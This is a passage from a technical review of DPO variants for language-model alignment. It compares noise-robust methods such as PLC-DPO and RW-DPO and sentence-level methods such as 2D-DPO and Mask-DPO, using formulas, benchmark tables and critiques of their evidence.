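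Each state has its own loss. With $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ as before, the clean state uses the DPO loss $\ell(m)$ and the flipped state uses $\ell(-m)$, the loss for the opposite label. The tied state uses $\ell(-|m|)$, which is lowest at a margin of zero. PLC-DPO mixes the three and then blends the mixture with standard DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\gamma C)\,\ell(m)+\gamma C\,\big[q_{\text{clean}}\,\ell(m)+q_{\text{flip}}\,\ell(-m)+q_{\text{tie}}\,\ell(-|m|)\big].$$

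The factor $\gamma$ is zero during a warm-up, the first 7% of training, and then rises to at most 0.85. The factor $C$ is a confidence gate:

$$C=\left(\frac{\max(q)-1/3}{2/3}\right)^{0.8}.$$

$C$ is 0 when the three states are equally likely and 1 when one state has all the weight. For the example pair, $C$ is 0.90, and at full strength about 70% of the pair's total weight goes to the reversed label. Each update treats the weights $q$ as constants, so the model cannot lower its loss simply by changing them.

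Because PLC-DPO subtracts the mean margin, it can treat a correct label as flipped. Suppose every label in a dataset is correct, and the margins have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A pair with a margin of 1 then has a $z$ of −1, so PLC-DPO trains mostly on the reverse of its label, even though the label is correct and the model agrees with it. Something similar seems to happen in practice. When Cho and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in one test, PLC-DPO gave the "flipped" state the largest weight for 26% of the pairs. Natural errors may account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

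### Fifty-seven comparisons with DPO

The main evidence for PLC-DPO is a set of 57 judged win rates against DPO trained on the same data. Each of these "cells" combines a training dataset, a base model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a set of test prompts. All methods trained for one pass, and the judge was Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model. The mean win rates for four of the six methods were:

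| Training data | Cells | PLC-DPO | "rDPO" | Dr. DPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 21 | 60.7% | 45.4% | 50.2% | 59.6% |
| Golden HH | 15 | 74.3% | 78.9% | 52.7% | 39.0% |
| Nectar-60k | 14 | 50.6% | 49.2% | 48.5% | 34.6% |
| ORPO-mix-40k | 7 | 50.2% | 48.1% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| All | 57 | 60.5% | 55.5% | 50.3% | 46.7% |

PLC-DPO has the highest mean, and its worst cell is 41.2%, compared with 12.7% for ROPO. But the 57 cells come from only ten trained models per method, and PLC-DPO gained almost nothing on two of the four datasets.

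It is unclear which method came second. The description of the experiments attributes "rDPO" to a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues, which adds a length penalty to DPO. The section on related work cites Ray Chowdhury and colleagues for robust DPO, which corrects for a known flip rate. A flip rate or a length penalty among the baseline settings would identify the method, but the paper gives neither. The 55.5% therefore cannot count as a result for the robust DPO loss, and the citation in the experiments suggests that it isn't one.

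The size of PLC-DPO's lead also depends on the judge. With the reward model as judge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on UltraFeedback with PLC-DPO had a win rate of 61.4% on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts and 76.9% on the Vicuna prompts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging responses from the same model to 200 of the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts and all of the Vicuna prompts, the win rates were 56.8% and 61.3%. ROPO's were 56.5% and 55.0% with the same judge.

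### Flips, ties and ablations

The flip test in the paper's main text uses the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and the Vicuna set, which has only 80 prompts. PLC-DPO's win rates against DPO trained on the original labels were 66.9%, 65.6%, 71.3% and 61.9% with 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped. ROPO came next at 55.6%, 55.0%, 65.0% and 56.9%, while Dr. DPO fell from 51.3% to 33.8%. At 30% flips, PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO is 5 points, or four prompts, which is about the standard error of a win rate on 80 prompts. Win rates vary at least as much with the random seed. In a separate test with three seeds, PLC-DPO's win rate on this set had a standard deviation of 7 points, and DPO averaged only 41.3% against one of its own runs.

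In a larger test with clearer results, Cho and colleagues flipped labels in Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k and measured each method's win rate against DPO trained on the same labels, averaged over three prompt sets. These win rates should rise as DPO gets worse. At 30% flips, PLC-DPO scored 72.3% and 69.5% on the two datasets, and ROPO scored 69.3% and 68.7%. The two methods are hard to tell apart on noisy data, but with no added flips, ROPO scored only 25.9% on Nectar-60k and PLC-DPO scored 50.0%. PLC-DPO's main advantage over ROPO may be that it does less harm when the labels are good.

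To test the tied state, the researchers replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs of equally scored responses in random order. PLC-DPO's win rate over DPO rose from 58.3% to 68.5%. The tied state seems to have contributed little to this gain. When the researchers scored the pairs with a model trained on the original data, the tied weight averaged 0.094 for the added ties and 0.084 for the other pairs. The flipped weight differed more, averaging 0.194 for the added ties and 0.127 for the other pairs. On MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair, the tied weight rose only from 0.081 for pairs with unanimous raters to 0.100 for pairs that most raters called a tie.

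The ablations, in which the researchers removed one part of the method at a time, point the same way:

| Version | Mean win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| Full PLC-DPO | 59.0% |
| No tied state | 57.6% |
| No running standardisation | 57.5% |
| Only down-weighting, no correction | 53.4% |
| No flipped state | 51.6% |
| No warm-up or confidence gate | 48.9% |

Reversal and its safeguards matter most. These figures are averages over four prompt sets that the researchers chose because the full method showed the clearest trend on them. The same 1.5-billion-parameter model averages 54.2% over all seven sets.

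### RW-DPO: a reliability weight for each pair

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair an unknown weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the probability that its label reports the true preference and not the opposite. The model then expects the observed label with probability

$$P(\text{label})=w\,\sigma(m)+(1-w)\,\sigma(-m).$$

This is the exact likelihood that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues set aside in favour of rDPO, with a separate flip probability $1-w$ for each pair instead of one rate for all. The pair's gradient weight becomes

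$$\frac{(2w-1)\,\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)}{w\,\sigma(m)+(1-w)\,\sigma(-m)}.$$

At $w=1$ this equals the DPO weight $\sigma(-m)$, and at $w=1/2$ it is zero. When $w<1/2$ it is negative, so training moves the model towards the opposite label.

If nothing held the weights in place, the best choice would be 1 for every pair the model agrees with and 0 for every other pair, and the model would simply declare itself right everywhere. RW-DPO therefore charges a penalty for each departure from full trust. Writing $v=-\log w$, so that full trust is $v=0$, the penalty is

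$$\lambda v-\frac{v^2}{2a}\ \text{ for } v\le a\lambda,\qquad \frac{a\lambda^2}{2}\ \text{ beyond that.}$$

The penalty has a slope of $\lambda$ at $v=0$, so mild disagreement leaves a weight at exactly 1. The slope then declines to zero, so the penalty for complete reversal is finite.

Training alternates between the weights and the model. The weight step divides the margin by a robust estimate of the spread of all margins, without subtracting the mean as PLC-DPO does, and converts the resulting $z$ into an agreement $A=\tanh(z/2)$, which lies between −1 and 1. If $A$ is zero or positive, the new weight is 1. Otherwise it is

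$$w_{\text{new}}=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{k\,(1-A)}{2|A|\,(1+k)}\right\},\qquad k=\max\left\{0,\ \lambda+\frac{\log w}{a}\right\},$$

where $k$ is the slope of the penalty at the current weight. On the first pass, this leaves the weight at 1 unless $z$ is below $-\log(1+\lambda)$. As a weight falls, $k$ falls too, so a pair that the model keeps contradicting can lose more weight at each update. Once $k$ reaches zero, the next update sets the weight to exactly 0.

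The settings determine whether any weight gets that far. In the language-model test, which was RW-DPO's most practical, the first threshold was a $z$ of −0.85, and the other constant made reversal impossible. A pair at a $z$ of −2 settles at a weight of about 0.64, and no weight falls below 0.54. RW-DPO still removed almost all of some pairs' influence on training, because a pair with a weight of 0.54 keeps at most 8% of the gradient weight it would have under DPO.

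### How much one label can reveal

There is a limit to how well any method can spot a flip. Suppose the true margin $d$ is known exactly, the pair has one label, and the label is as likely to be flipped as not. The best rule is to call the label flipped if it contradicts the true preference. This rule fails when an unflipped label goes to the worse response by chance, or when a flip turns such a label back into one that looks right. Luo and colleagues show that the smallest possible error rate is

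$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

That is 27% at a true margin of 1, 12% at 2 and 2% at 4.

Even odds of a flip are a pessimistic assumption, and the case for reversing labels is even weaker at realistic rates. If 10% of labels are flipped, a label that contradicts a true margin of 2 has only a 45% chance of being flipped, so keeping it is more likely to be correct. At this rate, reversal becomes the better choice once the margin exceeds 2.20, which is also the threshold above which reversed pairs outweigh correct ones in DPO's gradient.

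Finding *every* flip in a dataset of $n$ pairs requires a true margin of at least about $\log n$ on every pair. For the roughly 20,000 pairs in the language-model test, that means a margin of 9.9, where 99.995% of raters share the preference. Luo and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified linear model, RW-DPO finds the clear-cut flips and the right direction of preference even when a fixed share of labels is wrong. The proof assumes that the first DPO fit already points in nearly the right direction, and it does not cover the settings they used for the language model.

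### Simulations with known answers

The researchers can measure errors exactly in the same linear model because they know the true preference and every flip. When flips were random, the relative error in the estimated preference, averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, was 0.632 for DPO, 0.406 for rDPO, 0.394 for PLC-DPO and 0.381 for RW-DPO.

The most informative comparison is with the exact likelihood that uses a single flip rate for all pairs, which scored 0.385. Individual weights therefore add very little when flips are random. They help more when there are no flips, where RW-DPO's error was 0.178, compared with 0.311 for the single-rate method. With random flips, the methods differed mainly in how well they recovered the strength of the preference. Their estimates of its direction were all off by 21° to 22°, compared with 9° for a fit to the correct labels.

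RW-DPO's flags are mostly right when the mistakes are obvious. In a test that flipped labels only on pairs whose true margin was at least 3.5, it flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the correct ones, so 91% of its flags were right. PLC-DPO flagged 99% of the flipped labels but also 15% of the correct ones, so only 35% of its flags were right. Every method was tuned on validation data with correct labels, which developers seldom have.

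### The language-model test

For the language-model test, Luo and colleagues used PLC-DPO's published code and training recipe. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for two passes on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with three random seeds for each flip rate, and gave cDPO and rDPO the true rate. Skywork-Reward-V2 then compared the responses to 2,000 prompts with those of DPO trained on the original labels. The judged win rates were:

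| Method | No added flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

With 30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO still produced better models than DPO did with no labels flipped. The two methods are indistinguishable, since they averaged 54.0% and 54.1% over the three flip rates and RW-DPO's result at 30% varied by 2.9 points between seeds. This experiment is a better test of resistance to noise than the one with 80 prompts, although it covers only one small model, one dataset and random flips.

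### What causes the gains?

Both methods also beat DPO without added label flips, so correcting those flips cannot fully explain their advantage. The methods may also be correcting natural errors in UltraFeedback. Or they may act as regularisation, limiting how closely the model fits its training data, whether or not the labels are right.

Part of PLC-DPO and RW-DPO's advantage over DPO on unflipped labels comes from learning faster. Against DPO trained for two passes, one-pass DPO scored 37.8%, while one-pass PLC-DPO scored 48.5% and one-pass RW-DPO, with a different setting, scored 48.8%. Their lead over DPO was about 11 points after one pass but only 3 or 4 after two. The leads in the PLC-DPO paper come from one pass, so they may be partly due to DPO not having finished learning.

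Both methods often correct the wrong labels. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the added flips, but also 11% to 13% of the other pairs. Added flips made up 24%, 40% and 50% of its flags at the three flip rates. PLC-DPO put about 11% of its weight on reversed labels, and the share of that weight on flipped pairs matched chance. The comparison is a little unfair to PLC-DPO, because Luo and colleagues recomputed its weights from the finished model, which had seen every flipped label twice and may have memorised some of them. They took RW-DPO's weights during the second pass. Cho and colleagues recorded PLC-DPO's weights during training with 20% random flips, and found that the average weight on the reversed label was 0.473 for flipped pairs and 0.197 for the rest.

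Natural errors could make RW-DPO's flags more accurate than they look, since a flag on an unflipped pair may be right. Suppose 20% of the original labels were already wrong and the model reacts to those errors as it does to random flips. The detection rates at 10% added flips would then imply that 76% of the flags fell on wrong labels, rather than the 24% that fell on added flips. With 10% natural errors, it would be 47%. These estimates are generous, because natural errors are probably concentrated on close pairs, where they are hardest to detect.

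Other results are difficult to explain by label repair. PLC-DPO's largest gains came on Golden HH, where GPT-4 wrote the chosen responses and few labels can be wrong. Both methods also ranked held-out pairs less accurately than DPO, though they should rank them more accurately if they work by recovering the true labels. With 30% of labels flipped, ranking accuracy on unflipped test pairs was 65.3% for DPO, 61.0% for PLC-DPO and 61.2% for RW-DPO. Conservative DPO had the highest accuracy, 66.9%, but the lowest judged win rate.

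Simple regularisation does not explain PLC-DPO's higher win rate either. With 10% of labels flipped, cDPO puts exactly 10% of every pair's weight on the reversed label, and PLC-DPO puts about 11% there on average, yet cDPO's win rate was 43.9% and PLC-DPO's was 53.7%. PLC-DPO differs in applying its corrections to pairs with low margins, whether their labels are right or wrong.

Both methods most plausibly help by limiting the influence of the pairs that are hardest for the model to fit. These include many flipped pairs, and the flipped pairs with very negative margins do the most damage in standard DPO, so a method can prevent much of the harm while missing most of the flips. Some of the other hard pairs are correctly labelled, and limiting their influence would account for the lower ranking accuracy. Two experiments would help test this explanation. In one, people would check a sample of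 the flagged pairs that the experimenters had not flipped. In the other, the model would be trained with the same corrections applied to randomly chosen pairs instead.

### When a model confirms its own mistakes

A method that reverses labels based on the model's own margins can turn a correct label into a wrong one, whereas discounting can only weaken its influence. For example, if a model favours confident answers and its margins contradict a correct vote for "I'm not sure", reversal trains the model to prefer the confident answer. The margins then shift further towards confidence and contradict the next such vote more strongly.

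Cho and colleagues checked for this in several ways. The first fifth of training, when the margins are least reliable, accounted for only 1.9% of the total correction. On data with 20% of labels flipped, they lengthened the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training. The chance that a random flipped pair had a higher flipped weight than a random unflipped one barely changed, from 73.1% to 73.4%, and the mean win rate rose from 71.0% to 73.6%. They also compared the flipped weights with a separate reward model's scores on 8,000 held-out pairs. In 77.9% of comparisons, a pair whose label disagreed with those scores had a higher flipped weight than one whose label agreed. The reward model was the same Skywork model that judged the responses, so this result is as much evidence that PLC-DPO matches the judge's preferences as that it finds errors.

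These checks make a runaway process in the first steps of training unlikely. They are much weaker evidence about a bias that the model starts with or learns from the labels, because random flips do not create such a bias. The results were less reassuring in another of the paper's tests, which flipped the labels of hard pairs. The chance that a flipped pair had a higher flipped weight than an unflipped pair was 29% at a flip rate of 5%, 37% at 10%, 49% at 20% and 59% at 30%. At the lower rates, PLC-DPO treated the flipped labels as *more* reliable than the others. This could happen if the model had ranked those pairs wrongly from the start, because the flipped labels would then match its ranking.

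RW-DPO has the same weakness, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. If the wrong labels all follow another rule, such as a preference for length, the first DPO fit shifts towards that rule, and RW-DPO stays close to that fit. In their simulation of biased flips, at a flip rate of 10%, the estimated direction was off by 14° for RW-DPO and 16° for DPO. At 40%, both were off by more than 58°.

### Evidence from outside the margin

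Information about who gave a label, or about the text itself, could reduce this dependence on the model's own opinion. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate how reliable each annotator is. For an annotator with reliability $\eta$, the probability that a particular label is correct is

$$w=\frac{\eta\,\sigma(m)}{\eta\,\sigma(m)+(1-\eta)\,\sigma(-m)}.$$

RE-PO trains on the observed label with weight $w$ and on the opposite label with weight $1-w$, then moves $\eta$ towards the average of the annotator's recent values of $w$. The gradient weight is $w-\sigma(m)$, which is positive whenever $\eta$ is above one half. For annotators who are right more often than not, RE-PO therefore only discounts labels, although Cao and colleagues write that it reverses the direction of training on a wrong label.

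Training Llama-3-8B with RE-PO instead of DPO on MultiPref, which has labels from 227 people, raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1%. UltraFeedback does not identify annotators, so RE-PO treated all its labels as coming from one person. Mistral-7B's score then rose from 28.5% to 35.5% with a starting reliability of 0.9, but only to about 31% with the other three values tested. The RE-PO paper also warns that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to trust wrong labels.

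FA-DPO, from *When Human Preferences Flip*, predicts each pair's flip probability from the responses' length, their probability under the model and the model's margin. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B reached a ranking accuracy of 78.9% with FA-DPO and 65.0% with DPO, and its judged win rates over the starting model were 68.5% and 56.1%. The test suits FA-DPO unusually well, because the researchers scored pairs with a similar formula and flipped every pair above a threshold. FA-DPO uses only the average and the absolute difference of each feature across the two responses, so it can learn that raters make more mistakes on long responses but not that they favour the longer one.

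## 2D-DPO: scoring each sentence on several aspects

Even a correct label applies to a whole response, so DPO makes the bad sentences of a chosen response more probable and the good sentences of a rejected one less probable. 2D-DPO is meant to avoid this by scoring every sentence on five aspects, such as correctness and clarity, and using the scores as weights in the loss.

### Correct code after an error

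Computer programs show the problem clearly, because one wrong line can make an otherwise correct program fail. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation*, give an example of two 17-line programs that should calculate $x^2-y^2$ and test whether the result is prime. The programs differ only in line 16, where the chosen one has the right formula and the rejected one has $xy-(x-y)^2$. Line 17, which runs the test and returns the answer, is correct in both.

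Call the shared opening $p$, the right and wrong versions of line 16 $a$ and $b$, and the shared ending $e$. The opening has the same log-ratio in both programs, so it cancels, and the DPO margin becomes

$$m=\beta\,\big[u_\theta(a\mid p)-u_\theta(b\mid p)\big]+\beta\,\big[u_\theta(e\mid p,a)-u_\theta(e\mid p,b)\big].$$

The first bracket compares the two versions of line 16, as it should. The second lowers the probability of the correct line 17 whenever it follows the wrong line 16. Ren and colleagues object that the mistake has nothing to do with line 17, which the model should write the same way in either case.

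The same update also makes line 17 more probable after the correct version of line 16. The two contexts are almost identical, so the two effects largely offset each other, which reduces the harm. Ren and colleagues also accept that DPO can learn which tokens matter given enough data, but they had only 5,000 programming problems with test cases to train on.

Their solution, StructureCoder, removes a block such as a loop from a correct program and has the model fill the gap several times. It runs the tests on each version, pairs a passing block with a failing one, and computes the DPO loss on the block alone. When they put the ending back into the loss for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the pass rate on LiveCodeBench, their hardest benchmark, fell from 10.8% to 8.2%. Seven other scores changed by between −0.7 and +1.8 points, so the evidence of harm comes mainly from one benchmark. Adding the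 opening as well made almost no further difference, as expected if its contribution to the loss cancels.

### Five scores for every sentence

Test cases can locate errors in code but not in ordinary prose, so Li and colleagues, who developed 2D-DPO at Alibaba, used GPT-4o as a judge. It scored the responses in *HelpSteer 2*, a dataset of about ten thousand response pairs, to produce HelpSteer-2D. They split each response at sentence-ending punctuation, with special rules for code and tables, because longer segments would mix good and bad material and shorter ones would be hard to score.

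GPT-4o gave each sentence a score from 0 to 4 on every aspect, using a separate prompt for each so that one score would not influence another. A sentence's overall score $r_k$ is the weighted sum of the five:

| Aspect | Weight | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.3 | How well the sentence serves the user's request |
| Correctness | 0.4 | Whether it is free of false or invented information |
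| Safety | 0.1 | Whether it is safe (4) or unsafe (0), with nothing in between |
| Completeness | 0.1 | How much of the task the response has completed so far |
| Clarity | 0.1 | Whether it is clear and free of repetition |

In the Apollo 11 response, the true sentence about the landing date might score 2 for completeness, because it answers half of the question, and 4 for every other aspect, giving an overall score of 3.8. The false sentence about Aldrin might score 1 for helpfulness, 0 for correctness, 2 for completeness, and 4 for safety and clarity, giving an overall score of 1.3.

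Completeness is awkward to score by sentence because it depends on position. Li and colleagues' published scoring prompt requires that the completeness score never fall as a response goes on. In the prompt's example, a comprehensive definition of machine learning scores only 1 out of 4, presumably because it is the first sentence. An early sentence can therefore score lower than an equally good later one. Completeness has a weight of only 0.1, which keeps the difference small, but that difference can still determine how otherwise equal sentences rank.

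### Selecting and pairing the sentences

Write $u_\theta(s)$ for the log-ratio of a segment, the sum of its tokens' terms $\rho_t$. The simplest way to use the scores is to multiply each segment's log-ratio by its score:

$$-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_k r^w_k\,u_\theta(s^w_k)-\beta\sum_k r^l_k\,u_\theta(s^l_k)\Big),$$

where $w$ marks the chosen response and $l$ the rejected one. Li and colleagues go further and select the segments. If the two responses have $S_w$ and $S_l$ segments, they set $N$ to the smaller number, then keep the $N$ highest-scoring segments of the chosen response and the $N$ lowest-scoring ones of the rejected response. They pair the best chosen segment with the worst rejected one, the second best with the second worst, and so on. Each pair has its own term in the final loss:

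$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{2D}}=-\mathbb{E}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,r^w_k\,u_\theta(s^w_k)-\beta\,r^l_k\,u_\theta(s^l_k)\Big).$$

This loss has a separate term for each pair of segments, so it differs from DPO even when all the scores are equal. A pair with a negative margin produces a large update even if the model already separates the two responses as a whole. Long responses also count for more, since the loss sums the terms instead of averaging them.

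2D-DPO still relies on the label for the whole pair. If that label is reversed, the method trains the model towards the best sentences of the worse response and away from the worst sentences of the better one. This is probably less harmful than training on all the sentences in both responses with the label reversed.

### Can beta vary from token to token?

Multiplying a segment's log-ratio by a score has the same effect on the loss as changing beta for that segment's tokens. Li and colleagues therefore argue that the derivation of DPO still works when beta varies.

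Their argument treats writing as a series of decisions. At step $t$ the model has the prompt and the text so far, together called the state $s_t$, and chooses the next token $a_t$, which earns a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$. Let $V(s_t)$ be the highest total of rewards minus KL penalties that the model can expect from that state onwards. With a constant beta, the best policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

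The right-hand side is the token's advantage, which measures how much better the token is than what the model could expect from that state. Summing the advantages over a response cancels every $V$ except the prompt's. Both responses start from the same prompt, so its $V$ drops out of the difference between them, as $Z(x)$ did in the original derivation. Li and colleagues replace $\beta$ with $\beta_t$ and repeat the steps.

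This works if $\beta_t$ depends only on the text so far, because each state then has its own penalty and the values still cancel. But in the proof, $\beta_t$ can also depend on the token being chosen. Solving the maximisation correctly then leaves an extra term for every token, equal to the average $\beta_t$ over the possible next tokens minus the $\beta_t$ of the actual one. These terms do not generally cancel between the responses. The score that weights a sentence's first word even depends on the words that come after it.

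The separate terms for pairs of segments cause another difficulty, because two segments usually follow different text and so their starting values $V$ do not cancel. *Fine-grained Video Dubbing Duration Alignment with Segment Supervised Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly objects that standard DPO does not compare corresponding segments like for like. Li and colleagues justify the separate terms by setting $\beta_t$ to zero for all other tokens, but the formula for the best policy divides by $\beta_t$.

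The derivation also fits poorly with the purpose of the scores. In the RLHF objective, a larger beta keeps the model closer to the reference model. For a given reward, the theory implies that the best sentences of the chosen response should change *least*, but Li and colleagues want them to change most. The derivation is best read as motivation for 2D-DPO, and the support for the method comes from its experiments.

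### What the published code adds

The code contains two steps that are missing from the formula. It first rescales each score to $q=1+r/4$, which lies between 1 and 2. It then divides beta by the mean rescaled score of the selected segments, separately for each response. A chosen segment therefore has the coefficient

$$\beta\,\frac{q^w_k}{\bar q^{\,w}},$$

and a rejected one has the corresponding coefficient with $l$ in place of $w$. The paper's appendix describes an average over the whole batch, but the code uses the two responses of each pair. It also merges neighbouring sentences that have identical scores on all five aspects.

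Dividing by the mean keeps the average coefficient equal to beta, which makes comparisons with DPO fairer. But when $N$ is 1, it always gives the single selected segment a coefficient of beta, so the scores affect only which segment is selected.

The Apollo 11 pair is such a case, since the rejected response has one sentence. 2D-DPO keeps the true sentence and drops the false one. At a beta of 0.1, its loss is 0.60 in state A from the earlier example, where the false sentence had become more probable, and 0.44 in the better state B. DPO gave both states a loss of 0.47.

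If the rejected response had two sentences, 2D-DPO would also keep the false sentence about Aldrin. The rescaled scores of the chosen sentences would be 1.95 and 1.33, so at the start of training the false sentence would get 68% as much upward push as the true one. No chosen segment can get less than half the push of the best one, because the rescaled scores only run from 1 to 2. Weighting can therefore reduce a bad sentence's influence, but only selection can drop the sentence. Even then, it has some influence on training, because the researchers added a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning to every method except one that already included it.

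### Good sentences in rejected responses get more weight

In the rejected response, 2D-DPO gives more weight to the better sentences, when it should give more to the worse ones. Suppose the rejected response has two sentences, one scored 0 on every aspect and the other 4, and the chosen response is long enough for both to be selected. The rescaled scores are 1 and 2, with a mean of 1.5, so the coefficients are $0.67\beta$ for the worse sentence and $1.33\beta$ for the better one. At the start of training, every segment pair has the same margin, so 2D-DPO pushes the better sentence down twice as hard as the worse one, whereas DPO would push both equally.

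The loss multiplies every segment by its score, so better segments of the rejected response, which have higher scores, are penalised more. Without the rescaling, the effect would be even stronger, because the worse sentence would have a coefficient of zero and the whole penalty would fall on the better one. Li and colleagues get this backwards in their discussion of the gradient, where they conclude that "better parts of the rejected response receive less optimization".

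When the rejected response has more segments than the chosen one, selection drops the best rejected segments first, which limits the damage. Otherwise all the rejected segments stay, and many of them are good. In HelpSteer-2D, 42.7% of the sentences in rejected responses have the top score for helpfulness and 65.8% have the top score for correctness.

A simple correction would be to weight rejected segments by how bad they are, using $4-r$ in place of $r$. The coefficients in the example would then be $1.33\beta$ for the worse sentence and $0.67\beta$ for the better one. Running the method both ways would show how much the inversion hurts performance. The effect may be modest, because the weights differ by at most a factor of two.

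### Benchmark results

Li and colleagues trained three models on HelpSteer-2D. Two of them, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through extensive instruction tuning. The third, Llama-3-8B-SFT, had been fine-tuned on example answers but not on preferences, and its results appear only in the published version of the paper. The researchers also tested 1D-DPO, which scores segments on helpfulness alone, on the first two models. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the results were:

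| Model and method | Arena-Hard win rate (95% interval) | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted win rate | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 25.1% (23.0–27.1) | 30.7% | 7.31 |
| + DPO | 29.4% (27.6–31.3) | 29.1% | 7.28 |
| + 1D-DPO | 29.8% (27.4–32.0) | 31.1% | 7.31 |
| + 2D-DPO | 30.3% (28.4–32.7) | 31.5% | 7.43 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 25.4% (23.2–27.8) | 27.1% | 7.25 |
| + DPO | 25.9% (24.0–28.1) | 31.7% | 7.20 |
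| + 1D-DPO | 26.7% (24.4–28.5) | 31.8% | 7.34 |
| + 2D-DPO | 27.0% (25.1–29.0) | 32.1% | 7.44 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 3.0% (2.4–3.7) | 5.8% | 5.11 |
| + DPO | 3.7% (3.0–4.4) | 8.1% | 5.21 |
| + 2D-DPO | 6.9% (6.0–8.1) | 10.9% | 5.66 |

For the two instruction-tuned models, 2D-DPO leads DPO on Arena-Hard by 0.9 and 1.1 points, and each result is uncertain by about 2 points in either direction. The data for these models therefore don't support the paper's claim that 2D-DPO significantly outperforms earlier methods. 2D-DPO does beat DPO in all nine comparisons in the table, which is some evidence of a real advantage. But each method's nine scores come from only three trained models, apparently with one training run each, and the uncertainty intervals don't include the variation between runs.

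Beta makes more difference than the method. Li and colleagues used a beta of 0.2 for all the methods, and tried other values only for 2D-DPO on the Qwen model. There, 2D-DPO's Arena-Hard win rate was 29.2% at a beta of 0.1, 30.3% at 0.2 and 27.4% at 0.5. The comparison therefore uses the best setting found for 2D-DPO, while DPO might have done better at another value.

The result for Llama-3-8B-SFT is much stronger, because the Arena-Hard intervals are far apart. Li and colleagues suggest that the instruction-tuned models had less room to improve, which is plausible. Alternatively, 2D-DPO may have learned faster. All methods trained for 700 steps at a low learning rate, and DPO barely improved this model on Arena-Hard, so DPO may not have finished learning. 2D-DPO's margins grew fastest in the paper's training curves, but its KL divergence from the reference model was lower than DPO's, so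 it did not move further in every respect. Longer runs of both methods would help settle the question.

Li and colleagues describe a "noticeable decline" from 2D-DPO to 1D-DPO, but the difference on Arena-Hard is 0.5 points for one model and 0.3 for the other, which is too small to show that five aspects are better than one. They also scored the trained Qwen models' responses on each aspect, and 2D-DPO came first on all five. However, they used the same scoring prompts that had produced the training data, which gave 2D-DPO an advantage.

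It is also unclear whether the scores cause any of the gains. 1D-DPO and 2D-DPO both split the loss into separate terms for pairs of segments, which could help regardless of the scores. Testing a version with the same score for every segment, or with randomly shuffled scores, would separate the two effects.

### Mask-DPO and other later methods

*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the most convincing later sentence-level method, handles rejected responses better than 2D-DPO does. It targets only factual accuracy and marks each sentence as correct or incorrect. Only the log-ratios of correct sentences in the chosen response and incorrect sentences in the rejected one count towards the margin in its loss. The other sentences remain as context. In the example with two rejected sentences, if the better one was factually correct and the other was not, Mask-DPO would give them coefficients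 of zero and $\beta$ respectively.

To build the pairs, the researchers sampled several answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A separate model, ANAH-v2, checked every sentence, and the answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct sentences became the chosen and rejected responses. On 177 test questions about topics absent from the training data, the share of correct sentences was 49.2% before training, 68.4% after ordinary DPO on the same pairs and 77.5% after Mask-DPO. This comparison isolates the effect of the mask better than any of the 2D-DPO experiments isolate the effect of the scores. However, ANAH-v2 also graded the test answers. With FactScore, a separate fact-checking method, Mask-DPO had a smaller lead on the same questions, scoring 25.6% against 23.4% for DPO.

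On a second test set, which asked for biographies, Mask-DPO raised the FactScore from 30.3% to 39.4%, partly because the model wrote less. The average number of incorrect facts per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but the number of correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. A developer who wants detailed answers might not accept the loss of correct facts.

Other methods use larger segments. *SDPO* (2025) selects key stretches of a multi-turn conversation. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) computes separate losses for a model's reasoning and its answer, and *HiPO* (2026) computes them for a restated question, the reasoning about how to approach it, and the answer. These methods let developers choose each stage's weight, but a false sentence still gets the same coefficient as a true one in the same stage.

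*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) weights single tokens. It reduces the penalty on a token in the rejected response if lowering that token's probability would also make the chosen response less likely. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GAW-PO scored an average of 0.97 points higher across 11 benchmarks than one trained with DPO. The formula gives every rejected token a weight between 0.27 and 0.73, compared with 1 in DPO, so some of this gain may come from penalising rejected responses less overall.

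### How accurate are the scores?

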